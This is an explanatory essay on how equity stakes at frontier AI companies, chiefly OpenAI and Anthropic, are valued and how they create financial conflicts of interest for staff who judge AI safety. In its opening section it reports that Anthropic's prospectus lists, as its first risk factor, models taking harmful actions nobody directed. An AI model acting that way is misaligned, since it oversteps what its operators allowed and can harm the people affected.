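# How much frontier AI founders and employees stand to gain, and how that compares with past conflicts of interest

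## How a stake in an AI company is built and measured

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build most of the West's most capable AI systems. Like most technology firms, they pay founders and staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to receive shares later. As investors have bid up the price of AI companies, some of those holdings have become very large fortunes.

The size of these stakes matters because the people who hold the equity also judge the risk. Staff at AI companies design the safety tests, decide whether a model is ready for release and advise governments on what to regulate. A finding that leads to a delay could lower the price of their own shares. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 covers both the equity and the company's assessment of the risk. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports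 that the first of its 88 risk factors concerns models that take harmful actions nobody directed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the registration document that a company files with US regulators before it lists), still accused the company of playing the danger down "quite a lot". Even if he is right, a company has ordinary reasons to sound like a normal business to investors, and an outsider cannot tell whether anyone's shareholding influenced the wording.

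### What counts as a conflict of interest

Most later definitions of a conflict of interest start from *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), which the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Thompson distinguished a primary interest, which follows from a professional duty such as a doctor's duty to the patient, from a secondary interest, which is something else the same person wants. The secondary interest is usually money, and there is often nothing wrong with wanting it. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about the primary one. The idea is now used well beyond doctors. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden*, for example, applies it to pharmacists who are both health professionals and shop employees.

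*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, defines a conflict more precisely, as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence. A scientist who buys shares in a drug company therefore has a conflict from that day, even if every trial she runs is impeccable. If the money does bias her results, the chapter classes that as a separate offence, such as scientific misconduct.

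The committee had practical reasons for examining the situation rather than people's motives. Outsiders can seldom establish why someone made a decision, and a serious attempt would invade many people's privacy. The committee also rejected the idea that professionals should be judged by their decisions and not their finances, because most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and the experts who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This argument fits AI fairly well, since much of the evidence about whether a new model is safe is held by the company that wants to sell it.

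A safety researcher with $10 million in company stock has a conflict of interest, but this does not show that she is biased, let alone wrong.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies committee rated by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. Harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, how many people the consequences reach, and how accountable the person is to independent reviewers. The size of a stake is therefore only one of six factors. An office manager at an AI company might hold more stock than a safety researcher and still have a milder conflict, because the office manager does not decide which models the company releases.

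The committee thought it reasonable to assume that a larger sum is more likely to influence decisions. Its example was equity in a small biotechnology firm, which can soar in value or become worthless on the result of one clinical trial. It recommended measuring the sum against the typical income of the profession. The salary multiple, a stake divided by the holder's yearly cash salary, follows the same reasoning. The committee also warned that small gifts seem able to sway decisions without the recipient noticing, so a small stake does not guarantee neutrality. Ambition and the wish for recognition are secondary interests too, and policies concentrate on money largely because people can count it.

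### Options, stock units and vesting

Equity reaches employees mostly in two forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, the exercise price, which companies usually set at the share's value on the day they grant the option. If the share price rises, the employee pays the old price for something worth the new one. If it falls, the employee simply doesn't buy. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise of a whole share, delivered once the employee has met certain conditions. There is no exercise price to pay, so an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does. (OpenAI long used an instrument of its own, the profit participation unit, which was a claim on a share of future profits.)

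Neither form belongs to the employee at once, because equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule. In an example of cliff vesting from FinTools' *Employee Stock Options for the Recipient Part IV* (2013), an employee receives 1,000 options with a ten-year life and cannot exercise any until all of them vest on a single day three years later. American start-ups more often vest a quarter of the grant on the first anniversary and the rest in small instalments over three more years, so an employee who leaves in the first year gets nothing.

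Private companies often attach a further condition to RSUs, typically that the company lists on a stock exchange or is sold. They do this because US employees owe income tax when an RSU turns into a share, and may have no way to sell shares in a private company to pay it. Exercising options can cause a similar problem. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) describes staff at companies that stay private for years who owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it.

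Equity vests as an employee stays at the company, so someone who resigns over a safety decision usually forfeits the unvested part. An estimate of what that person risks by speaking up should therefore include unvested equity, while an estimate of their wealth should exclude it or at least discount it.

### Where the share price comes from

A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so their price comes from occasional events. The most important is a funding round, in which investors negotiate a price for newly issued shares. Journalists then multiply that price by the total number of shares and report the result as the company's valuation. Between rounds, the board makes its own estimate for granting options, usually with a deduction because the shares are hard to sell (a "discount for lack of marketability").

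Anthropic's share price shows how fast such figures go out of date. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) compiles the prices up to October, all adjusted for the ten-for-one share split of September 2026. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives the listing price, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) gives the price of the first trade.

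| Date | Source of the price | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Funding round (Series E) | $5.61 |
| September 2025 | Funding round (Series F) | $14.10 |
| February 2026 | Funding round (Series G) | $25.91 |
| April 2026 | Organised sale by staff | $25.91 |
| May 2026 | Funding round (Series H) | $58.90 |
| 30 September 2026 | Board's estimate, as inferred by Protos | $71.43 |
| 9 October 2026 | Indication from Nasdaq Private Market | $85.10 |
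| 18 November 2026 | Listing price | $83.00 |
| 19 November 2026 | First trade on the exchange | $111.50 |

The value of 100,000 shares held throughout by one employee rose from $561,000 to about $11 million in twenty months. A statement such as "she holds $5 million in stock" therefore needs a date. The share count and price behind it also need to be both from before any stock split or both from after it, since a ten-for-one split multiplies the count by ten and divides the price by ten.

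The price in a funding round is also an imperfect measure of what staff hold, because investors buy preferred shares, which carry protections that employees' common shares lack. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) modelled 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, using the terms in their legal filings. Some recent investors had a guaranteed return if the company listed, a veto over a listing at a low price, or the right to get their money back before everyone else. On average, reported valuations were 48% above fair value, and common shares were overvalued by 56%. If that average applied to an employee's shares priced at $80 in a funding round, each would be worth about $51.

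The full gap in value between preferred and common shares probably does not apply to the leading AI companies. The protections attached to preferred shares lose value as a company becomes worth far more than it has raised, because it is then less likely to sell for less than its investors paid. When a company lists, its preferred shares normally convert into common shares, which closes the gap. While a company is private, the gap is still a reason to treat the value given for a stake as an upper estimate.

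When a company lists its shares, a much larger market sets the price instead of negotiation. The banks running the listing publish a price range, collect orders from investors and then set the price. According to Mint, Anthropic's range was $70 to $78, investors ordered several times the number of shares on offer, and the final price was $83. The first trade the next day was 34% higher. Once shares are trading, the price changes every trading day.

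### Turning shares into cash

Until an AI company goes public, staff can usually sell shares only when the company lets them, most often through a tender offer, an organised sale at a set price. In 2025 Anthropic invited current and former staff with at least two years' service to sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, at the price of its latest funding round, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone with $5 million in eligible shares could sell $1 million. Someone with $50 million could sell only $2 million, or 4%, and the value of the other $48 million would still depend on how the company did.

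The price in a tender can also be out of date. Anthropic's April 2026 sale used the February price, so a seller of 10,000 shares received about $259,000. A month later, investors valued the same shares at $589,000.

After a company lists its shares, insiders face a lock-up, during which they may not sell, or may sell only part of what they have. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide for investors, *Initial Public Offerings Lockup Agreements*, counts employees, their friends and family, and large shareholders among the insiders, and puts the usual term at 180 days. Cooley's *Early Lock-Up Releases* (2025) explains that the lock-up protects new shareholders, because a rush of insider sales could push down the price and suggest that the people who know the company best have little faith in it. The 180-day standard has been loosening. Cohen Milstein's *Locked Out* (2026) cites the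 rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, as an example of this protection weakening, and Anthropic's lock-up has more than a dozen separate release dates.

Even after a lock-up ends, staff who know company secrets risk breaking insider-trading law when they sell. Many therefore use a plan under US Rule 10b5-1 that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. According to Mint, they must wait at least 30 days after making the plan before they can sell.

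These limits keep people invested in a single company for longer than a financial adviser would recommend. If an employee privately concludes that a safety problem will sharply lower the share price, the limits also prevent them from simply selling before they speak out.

### The formulas, with an invented example

A stake in options is the number of shares multiplied by the difference between the share price and the exercise price:

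stake = number of shares × (share price − exercise price)

If the share price is at or below the exercise price, the stake is zero. For shares and RSUs the exercise price is zero, so the stake is the number of shares times the price. Accountants call the result for options their intrinsic value. The formula also works for a whole company. Anthropic had 1.77 billion options outstanding at the end of September 2026, with an average exercise price of $2.91. At the share price of $71.43 that Protos inferred, their intrinsic value is about $121 billion, close to the $119 billion that Anthropic disclosed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

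Sensitivity is the change in the stake's value when the share price moves by 10%. As long as the share price stays above the exercise price, sensitivity equals the number of shares times a tenth of the share price.

Suppose three hypothetical employees work at a company whose shares are worth $80, and each earns a cash salary of $250,000. The early hire has 100,000 options with an exercise price of $2. The later hire also has 100,000 options, but with an exercise price of $75, because the shares were already expensive when they joined. The third has 6,250 RSUs.

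| | Early hire | Later hire | RSU holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake at $80 | $7.8 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Salary multiple | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Stake if the price falls 10%, to $72 | $7.0 million | $0 | $450,000 |
| Stake if the price rises 10%, to $88 | $8.6 million | $1.3 million | $550,000 |

The early hire loses $800,000 from the fall, about 10% of the stake. The later hire loses everything that exercising options today would bring in. The RSU holder, whose stake is the same on paper as the later hire's, loses $50,000. So two people with equal stakes on paper can stand to lose very different amounts from a week of bad news, and the person most exposed may be a recent recruit.

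Immediate exercise value understates what the later hire's options are worth, because they may run for years and the share price can recover. In the FinTools example, an option with an exercise price of $40 on a $40 share, and seven years left, has an intrinsic value of zero, but the standard Black-Scholes formula values it at $18.23. Under the same assumptions (40% yearly volatility and a 2.5% interest rate), the later hire's options are worth about $3.8 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce that value by about 16%.

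The model overstates the option's value because it assumes an investor who can sell at any time. Employees generally can't, so they often exercise early and give up the value of the remaining time. *Valuing Employee Stock Options* builds a model that allows for this and concludes that employee options may be worth much less than conventional formulas suggest. The later hire's stake is worth somewhere between $500,000 and $3.8 million, but the exact value can't be determined.

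Economists who study executive pay have dealt with the same difficulty for decades. *Estimating the Value of Employee Stock Option Portfolios* (Core and Guay, 2002) showed how to estimate an option portfolio's value, and its sensitivity to the share price, from a single year's public filing. In the paper's samples of chief executives' options, the method captured more than 99% of the variation. Its estimates were most biased for executives with many options whose exercise price was above the share price. For early staff at AI companies, whose exercise prices are a few dollars or less, the simple formula gives nearly the same value as more elaborate ones, but for recent hires with options the values can differ several times over.

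### Why averages and pay figures mislead

Companies disclose totals for their staff but rarely say who holds what. NDTV Profit calculated an average for Anthropic by valuing 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion RSUs at the $83 listing price, which gives about $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. NDTV Profit cautions that this is not what each employee holds, and there are several problems with using the average to describe any individual's stake.

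The smallest error is leaving out the exercise price, which would reduce the pool by about $5 billion, or some 2%. A more serious error is that the pool includes equity held by former employees, while the 5,300 people counted are all current staff. Much of the equity was also unvested. According to The Business Times, about $73 billion of the $119 billion in option gains at the end of September was available to exercise. The pool also omits shares that employees already own outright, which makes the average per employee too low rather than too high.

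The largest problem with the average is skew. If one of ten colleagues holds $91 million and the other nine hold $1 million each, the average is $10 million, though none of them holds close to that amount. Anthropic's early staff, unlike later staff, received options at a tiny fraction of today's price. The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees could hold $1 million or more in vested equity before tax. Reuters could not verify the model behind this estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, a large part of the workforce has less than a fortieth of the average in vested equity.

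Turning equity into cash also costs money. The early hire in the invented example pays $200,000 to exercise. The later hire must find $7.5 million to collect a gain of $500,000, unless a broker or the company advances it. Tax can take about half of the gain from a high earner in California. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) notes that the accounting total for options is not cash that anyone has received. Comparisons still usually use pre-tax figures, since personal tax bills are private. Comparisons with past decades also need an adjustment for inflation.

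Published pay figures can also mislead because stock-based compensation, as reported in a company's accounts, measures equity at its value on the grant date. The company spreads that cost over the vesting period and does not raise it when the share price climbs. Suppose the early hire received those 100,000 options when the shares were worth $2. Under the Black-Scholes assumptions used above, the company would record a cost of about $91,000. It would record about $3.4 million for the later hire's options, granted at $75. The later hire's equity pay would appear 37 times as large, even though the early hire's stake is now worth more than 15 times as much.

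Anthropic options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, according to The Business Times. An option cannot be worth more than the share it buys, so if the company set those exercise prices at the going share price, it recorded the options in its accounts at an average of no more than 52 cents each. At the listing price, each option was worth $82.48 to its holder.

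## OpenAI: profit units, share sales and Greg Brockman's holding

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. A nonprofit has no owners, so OpenAI had no shares to offer its staff. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay employees with something close to equity. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary and limited how much investors and staff could earn from it, an arrangement called a "capped-profit" company.

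### How profit participation units worked

OpenAI granted profit participation units (PPUs) instead of the options or RSUs that another technology company would have granted. Each PPU was a claim on a share of the subsidiary's future profits. Outside investors also bought a share of the profits rather than ownership of OpenAI, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity, it's selling shares of profits*.

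OpenAI had no profits to share and still spends more than it earns, so the value of a PPU depended on what an investor would pay for it. Employees could generally sell only in tender offers, and OpenAI chose the dates and participants. New hires could not sell during their first two years, and until 2024, people who left could lose even their vested units under the company's exit agreements.

OpenAI also capped the growth of employees' units at ten times their original value, so a recruit who received $2 million of PPUs could get at most $20 million for them. If the company's value had risen twelvefold since the recruit joined, $2 million of ordinary shares would have grown to $24 million, and a 10% fall in the price would have cost their owner $2.4 million. The PPUs would have stayed at $20 million after a 10% fall or a 10% rise, so their holder's sensitivity would have been zero.

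A cap like this weakens the conflict of interest of anyone who reaches it, since they gain nothing from further growth. It has very little effect on the conflict for recent hires, whose units are still far below the limit.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The change removed the limit on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with equity in the company now owns the same type of traditional stock, which grows in value along with the company. McKay, in *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*, described the deal as nonprofit "control" (his quotation marks) with unlimited returns for investors.

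When OpenAI converted its profit units into shares, employees exchanged a capped claim on profits for a share in the company. *Our structure* doesn't give the conversion rate, so an outsider can't work out how much any individual gained that day. Someone close to the old cap had little to gain from another doubling of OpenAI's value, but would now benefit in full. That would apply mainly to the earliest staff, who are often also the most senior.

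After the restructuring, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. *OpenAI completes its restructuring into a for-profit Big Tech goliath* (2025), from the newsletter Shopifreaks, divided that remainder into 26% for employees and 20% for other investors. The employee share probably includes former staff, because the two parts add up to nearly all of the 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, so the employees' 26% was worth about the same.

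The Foundation is supposed to put the mission first, but its shares in the company give it a conflict of interest. It appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The Foundation's shares would lose about $13 billion in value if the price fell by 10%, and it receives extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The conflict is milder than an employee's because the money would go to charitable work and not to the directors personally. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no vote on the company's board. Still, a decision to hold back a product could shrink the Foundation's budget for its other purposes, such as medical research.

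OpenAI has since moved closer to the usual kinds of equity. Its hiring materials mention RSUs and options, although SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* notes that the materials don't describe a single standard package. Two people who joined in the same month may therefore hold different kinds of equity, which respond differently to changes in OpenAI's valuation.

### How much staff have sold

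OpenAI has periodically let staff sell some of their holdings, starting well before any stock-market listing. Some sold units in early 2024, and three larger sales followed. The table combines reports from Mint and Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*. Its last column shows the amount sold as a share of the company's valuation.

| Date of sale | Amount sold | Valuation | Buyer | Share of the company sold |
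|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Outside investors | 1.0% |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors | 1.3% |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself | 0.8% |

The outside investors included the venture firm Thrive Capital and the Japanese technology group SoftBank. Neither report gives a limit on what one person could sell, so the figures show the total cash staff took out but not each person's share.

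Staff received about $15 billion in the three sales, which is much more than their salaries but a small fraction of what they still hold. The $852 billion valuation dates from a funding round in March 2026 and includes the $122 billion that investors put in. The shares that existed before the round were therefore worth about $730 billion, which makes the staff's 26% stake worth about $190 billion. The August sale would have turned less than 4% of this into cash. This estimate ignores new grants and sales since October 2025, but those would have to be very large to change it much.

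OpenAI's valuation rose 70% between October 2025 and March 2026, but part of that rise was new money, and the existing shares, including those held by staff, gained only about 46%. Someone who sold $1 million of stock in October missed roughly $460,000 of further gain but no longer risked a fall in the share price.

In the August sale, OpenAI bought the shares with its own money at the valuation from the March round. The price an outside investor pays is some evidence of what the stock is worth, because an investor who overpays loses money. A company buying from its own staff has other motives, such as keeping them content, and the sale did not test whether outsiders would still pay the March price. It also moved part of the company's cash, much of which came from investors, to its employees.

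In June 2026, Altman told staff that an upcoming sale, probably the one that closed in August, would price the stock at $687.69 a share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. At that price, an employee with 1,000 shares would have had a stake of about $690,000 and a sensitivity of about $69,000.

These sales affect conflicts of interest by reducing a person's financial stake in the company and giving them savings that make it easier to resign. But they also show employees that OpenAI shares can be turned into cash, which may make their remaining shares feel more valuable.

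### The $1.5 million average

The best-known figure for pay at OpenAI is from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported at the end of 2025 that stock-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee. According to the chart notes in *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Tech Startup In History* (Low, 2026), a repost of the article, the figure is based on a projection for 2025 that OpenAI showed investors that summer. For about 4,000 employees, that average implies a total of roughly $6 billion.

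The *Journal* compared OpenAI's average stock-based compensation per employee with that of 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public. All 18 had listed in the previous 25 years. The *Journal* used data from Equilar, a firm that compiles pay figures from company filings, and converted the amounts into 2025 dollars. OpenAI's average was about 34 times the average for the 18, which puts theirs at around $44,000 per employee. OpenAI's average was also more than seven times what Google disclosed for 2003, the year before it listed.

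Other accounts give different ratios of OpenAI's figure to Google's. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, puts Google's figure at about $250,000 after inflation, one-sixth of OpenAI's. *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, from NCEO, a US organisation that promotes employee ownership, gives a ratio of 4.5 after inflation. According to the *Journal*'s notes, its figures are already adjusted for inflation, so the lower ratio may come from adjusting twice. A ratio of six or seven seems the better estimate.

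OpenAI's stock-based compensation was also set to be high relative to its revenue, at 46% in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the equivalent figure at 33% for Palantir, 15% for Google and 6% for Facebook, each in the year before listing. The average for the 18 companies was about 6%. OpenAI told investors it expected the annual cost to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030, which would take it from $6 billion to around $21 billion.

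The $1.5 million average is only a rough guide to what OpenAI's staff stand to gain. It is a mid-year forecast, and the number of employees was rising quickly. Reports in August 2025 put 1,000 people at roughly a third of the workforce, which implies about 3,000 employees. If the company averaged 3,500 employees over the year, the same $6 billion comes to $1.7 million each. As with Anthropic's average, a few very large grants may pull the figure up, and OpenAI has not published how it divides the total.

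The comparison with older companies is also uneven because, in 2003, US accounting rules let companies record no expense for options granted at the current share price. Figures for listings from that period can therefore leave out much of what employees received. A stricter rule would raise Google's number and narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

The average also covers only one year's grants, valued on the grant date. Someone who received $1 million of equity at the $157 billion valuation of November 2024 would have held more than $2 million a year later. The $1.5 million average is therefore likely to be far below the value of a long-serving employee's stake, though it may be far above that of a newcomer who has vested almost nothing. Fore reports that salaries for many jobs at OpenAI start at over $200,000, so an average grant is worth about seven years of starting pay.

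### Bonuses and the end of the vesting cliff

Competition for researchers pushed up pay at OpenAI during 2025, especially after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered some of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. More than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta. In August 2025, the day before OpenAI expected to launch GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for about 1,000 people. Top researchers would get mid-single-digit millions of dollars and engineers hundreds of thousands, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*.

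TechBriefly's *OpenAI offers special bonuses to retain AI talent* (2025) reports that the awards went to staff in the safety organisation as well as in applied engineering and scaling (building larger models), and that recipients could choose company stock, cash or a mixture. Choosing stock, unlike choosing cash, increased the amount a safety researcher would lose if their own findings led to a delay. Either way, the awards were paid quarterly over two years, which gave recipients a reason to stay.

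OpenAI also shortened the cliff, the wait before new employees' first equity vests, from the usual one year to six months in April 2025, and told staff in December that it would remove the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Despite the headline, the reported change would not give new employees their whole grant on arrival. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the change should encourage new employees to take risks.

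Simo presumably meant risks in their work, but the change also means employees lose less if they leave over a disagreement. Under the old rule, a recruit who resigned over a safety decision in the fifth month would have lost the entire grant. Without a cliff, the recruit keeps whatever has vested by then. The August 2025 bonuses have the opposite effect, since people who resign before the two years are over would normally give up the remaining payments.

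### Brockman's $30 billion

The most exact figures for individual stakes at OpenAI come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, who provided most of OpenAI's early funding and now owns a rival, xAI, accused them of abandoning the nonprofit's founding mission in order to make money. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers questioned OpenAI's founders under oath about their finances.

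On 4 May Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He received the stake when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. It equals about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. If the share price fell by 10%, Brockman would lose about $3 billion. Reports of the testimony did not include his salary, but even if he earned $1 million a year, his stake would be worth around 30,000 times his salary.

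Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, also confronted Brockman with his private journal. In 2017, two years before he received the stake, Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo asked him why he hadn't donated the bulk of his fortune to OpenAI's nonprofit. The $29 billion in the title is what would remain of the stake if Brockman kept the $1 billion he had written about.

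Brockman testified that his financial interests were, and still are, second to the nonprofit's mission. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* quotes him attributing what he had earned to "blood, sweat, and tears". These claims are compatible, since a person can work hard for a mission and also want to be rich.

Outsiders rarely get to read what an executive wrote privately about money, but Brockman's journal entry is weak evidence about safety decisions. Musk's side chose which passages to show the court, and we can't infer from Brockman's wanting a billion dollars in 2017 how he judged the risks of any model years later. Under the National Academies' definition, his stake creates a conflict of interest whatever he wrote in the journal.

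The usual discount on employees' common stock may not apply to Brockman's shares, since OpenAI says that all holders had the same type of stock after the restructuring, although investors who bought in March 2026 may have negotiated extra protections. Finding buyers would be a larger obstacle to getting full value for his shares. If OpenAI had spent the entire $7 billion in the August 2026 sale on Brockman's shares, he would have sold less than a quarter of his stake. Trying to sell the rest would probably push the price down, because investors would wonder why OpenAI's president wanted to sell.

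### Sutskever's $7 billion

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, testified a week after Brockman and confirmed that his stake was worth roughly $7 billion (Bloomberg, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). That is about 0.8% of the company, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $700 million.

According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever had thought about his concerns with Altman's leadership for around a year before he and other board members removed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned after five days, during which most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. If Sutskever already held most of his stake by then, as a co-founder probably did, he risked a very large sum of his own money by helping to remove Altman. His case shows that a big stake doesn't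 always prevent someone from acting against the company's short-term interest, but we can't tell from it how many people with smaller fortunes and similar doubts kept quiet.

Sutskever also kept the stake after leaving OpenAI, so he still has a conflict of interest when he talks about the company. A change in OpenAI's share price could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to him, though readers might treat a former employee's praise or criticism as independent.

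### Altman's missing equity and outside investments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds no shares in the company directly. His salary was $76,001 in 2024, according to Fore. In a *Vanity Fair* interview published in October 2026, he confirmed that his only exposure to OpenAI's share price was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* that he called his decision not to take equity a mistake.

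In 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the trial, Molo challenged him for not disclosing his indirect interest, the Mendocino Voice reports. By Altman's account the interest is small, and his statement was accurate about shares he owned himself. But it was incomplete, and a listener could reasonably have concluded that he had no financial interest in OpenAI's value.

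Altman's investments in other companies are much larger. Molo showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. According to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), they were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and $633 million in a financial software company. The week before, the US House oversight committee had asked Altman for information about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies.

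These holdings create a different conflict from Brockman's. When OpenAI buys something from a company that Altman partly owns, he has a duty to get a good deal for OpenAI and a personal interest in a good deal for the seller. That is mainly a problem for OpenAI's other shareholders and its nonprofit. The holdings may also affect safety, because AI data centres use a lot of electricity and slower AI development could reduce demand for the power Helion hopes to sell. This link is indirect, though, and Helion's value surely depends more on whether its reactors work.

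The standard measures don't capture any of this. Altman's stake in OpenAI is close to zero, so his sensitivity and salary multiple are too, but his holdings in the nine companies are worth more than 26,000 times his salary. He also has non-financial reasons to want OpenAI to succeed. When *Vanity Fair*'s interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman replied that this "would be closer to true", and said he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. Such ambition can also distort judgment, and selling shares wouldn't reduce it.

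Altman now thinks that owning no equity has made people trust him less, calling it a "big trust-destroying thing". He has a point, because people who can't see an ordinary motive may look for a hidden one. But if he had taken a stake like Brockman's, delaying a model could cost him billions of dollars, and the critics who now ask why he has no shares would question that conflict of interest instead.

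Altman's position hasn't changed. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in late 2026, Brockman recalled urging Altman to take equity when they were designing the company's structure, and Altman answered, "I should have listened to Greg," according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Neither announced an equity grant.

### A later listing and a lower target

A stock-market listing would give OpenAI's staff a regular market for their shares, but it now looks further away than it did in early 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, and Altman then told employees to expect one "within the next year". In September he ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety and saying it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*).

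If safety was the main reason for the delay, OpenAI put caution ahead of its employees' wish for cash. But it also had commercial reasons to wait. The Decoder noted in June that OpenAI was still burning cash and that its rival Anthropic had stronger growth figures. Mint, citing the data firm PitchBook, reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had preferred to list in 2027, while Altman leaned towards September 2026 at a $1 trillion valuation. Altman owns almost none of the stock, so he had less to lose from waiting than most of his colleagues.

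OpenAI has also had trouble raising money at the price it wanted. In September it sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion because some investors resisted the price, according to *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. In November it cut the amount to $20 billion, of which it had secured $11 billion, according to press reports summarised in The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*. By 1 December it had not completed the round, and it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

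The lower target of $1.25 trillion is still nearly 50% above the $852 billion valuation at which OpenAI bought shares from its staff in August, so employees could still see large gains. For now, most of their wealth is on paper. When OpenAI lowered its target from $1.4 trillion, the implied value of Brockman's stake fell from about $49 billion to about $44 billion. At the last price paid in a completed deal, his stake is worth a little under $30 billion.

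## Anthropic: what the 2026 prospectus shows

Much of what outsiders know about individual stakes at OpenAI comes from court testimony. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, had to disclose its leaders' stakes because companies that list in the US must do so. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. The prospectus gives exact holdings for the founders, the directors and the finance chief, but only totals for the other employees, about 5,300 people. Every published figure for a typical employee's stake is therefore an estimate.

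Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to The Decoder, and at $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026, according to Protos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, overtaking OpenAI for the first time. At the listing price it was worth about $1.5 trillion. The rise in valuation overstates existing shareholders' gains because Anthropic issued billions of new shares. From March 2025 to the listing, the valuation rose about 24-fold, while the share price rose about 15-fold.

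Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, according to Mint. They then fell below $83 before recovering, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026). On Friday 4 December the price was $126.00, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*, which makes the company worth about $2.3 trillion, counting options and stock units. Most published estimates of employees' wealth use the $83 listing price, so both $83 and $126 appear below.

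### The founders' holdings

Financial Express reproduces the prospectus's table of holdings. After the listing, each founder held between 237 million and 241 million shares.

| Founder | Role | Shares after the listing | Value at $83 | Value at $126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 237.3 million | $19.7 billion | $29.9 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 238.0 million | $19.8 billion | $30.0 billion |
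| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 240.8 million | $20.0 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 238.9 million | $19.8 billion | $30.1 billion |
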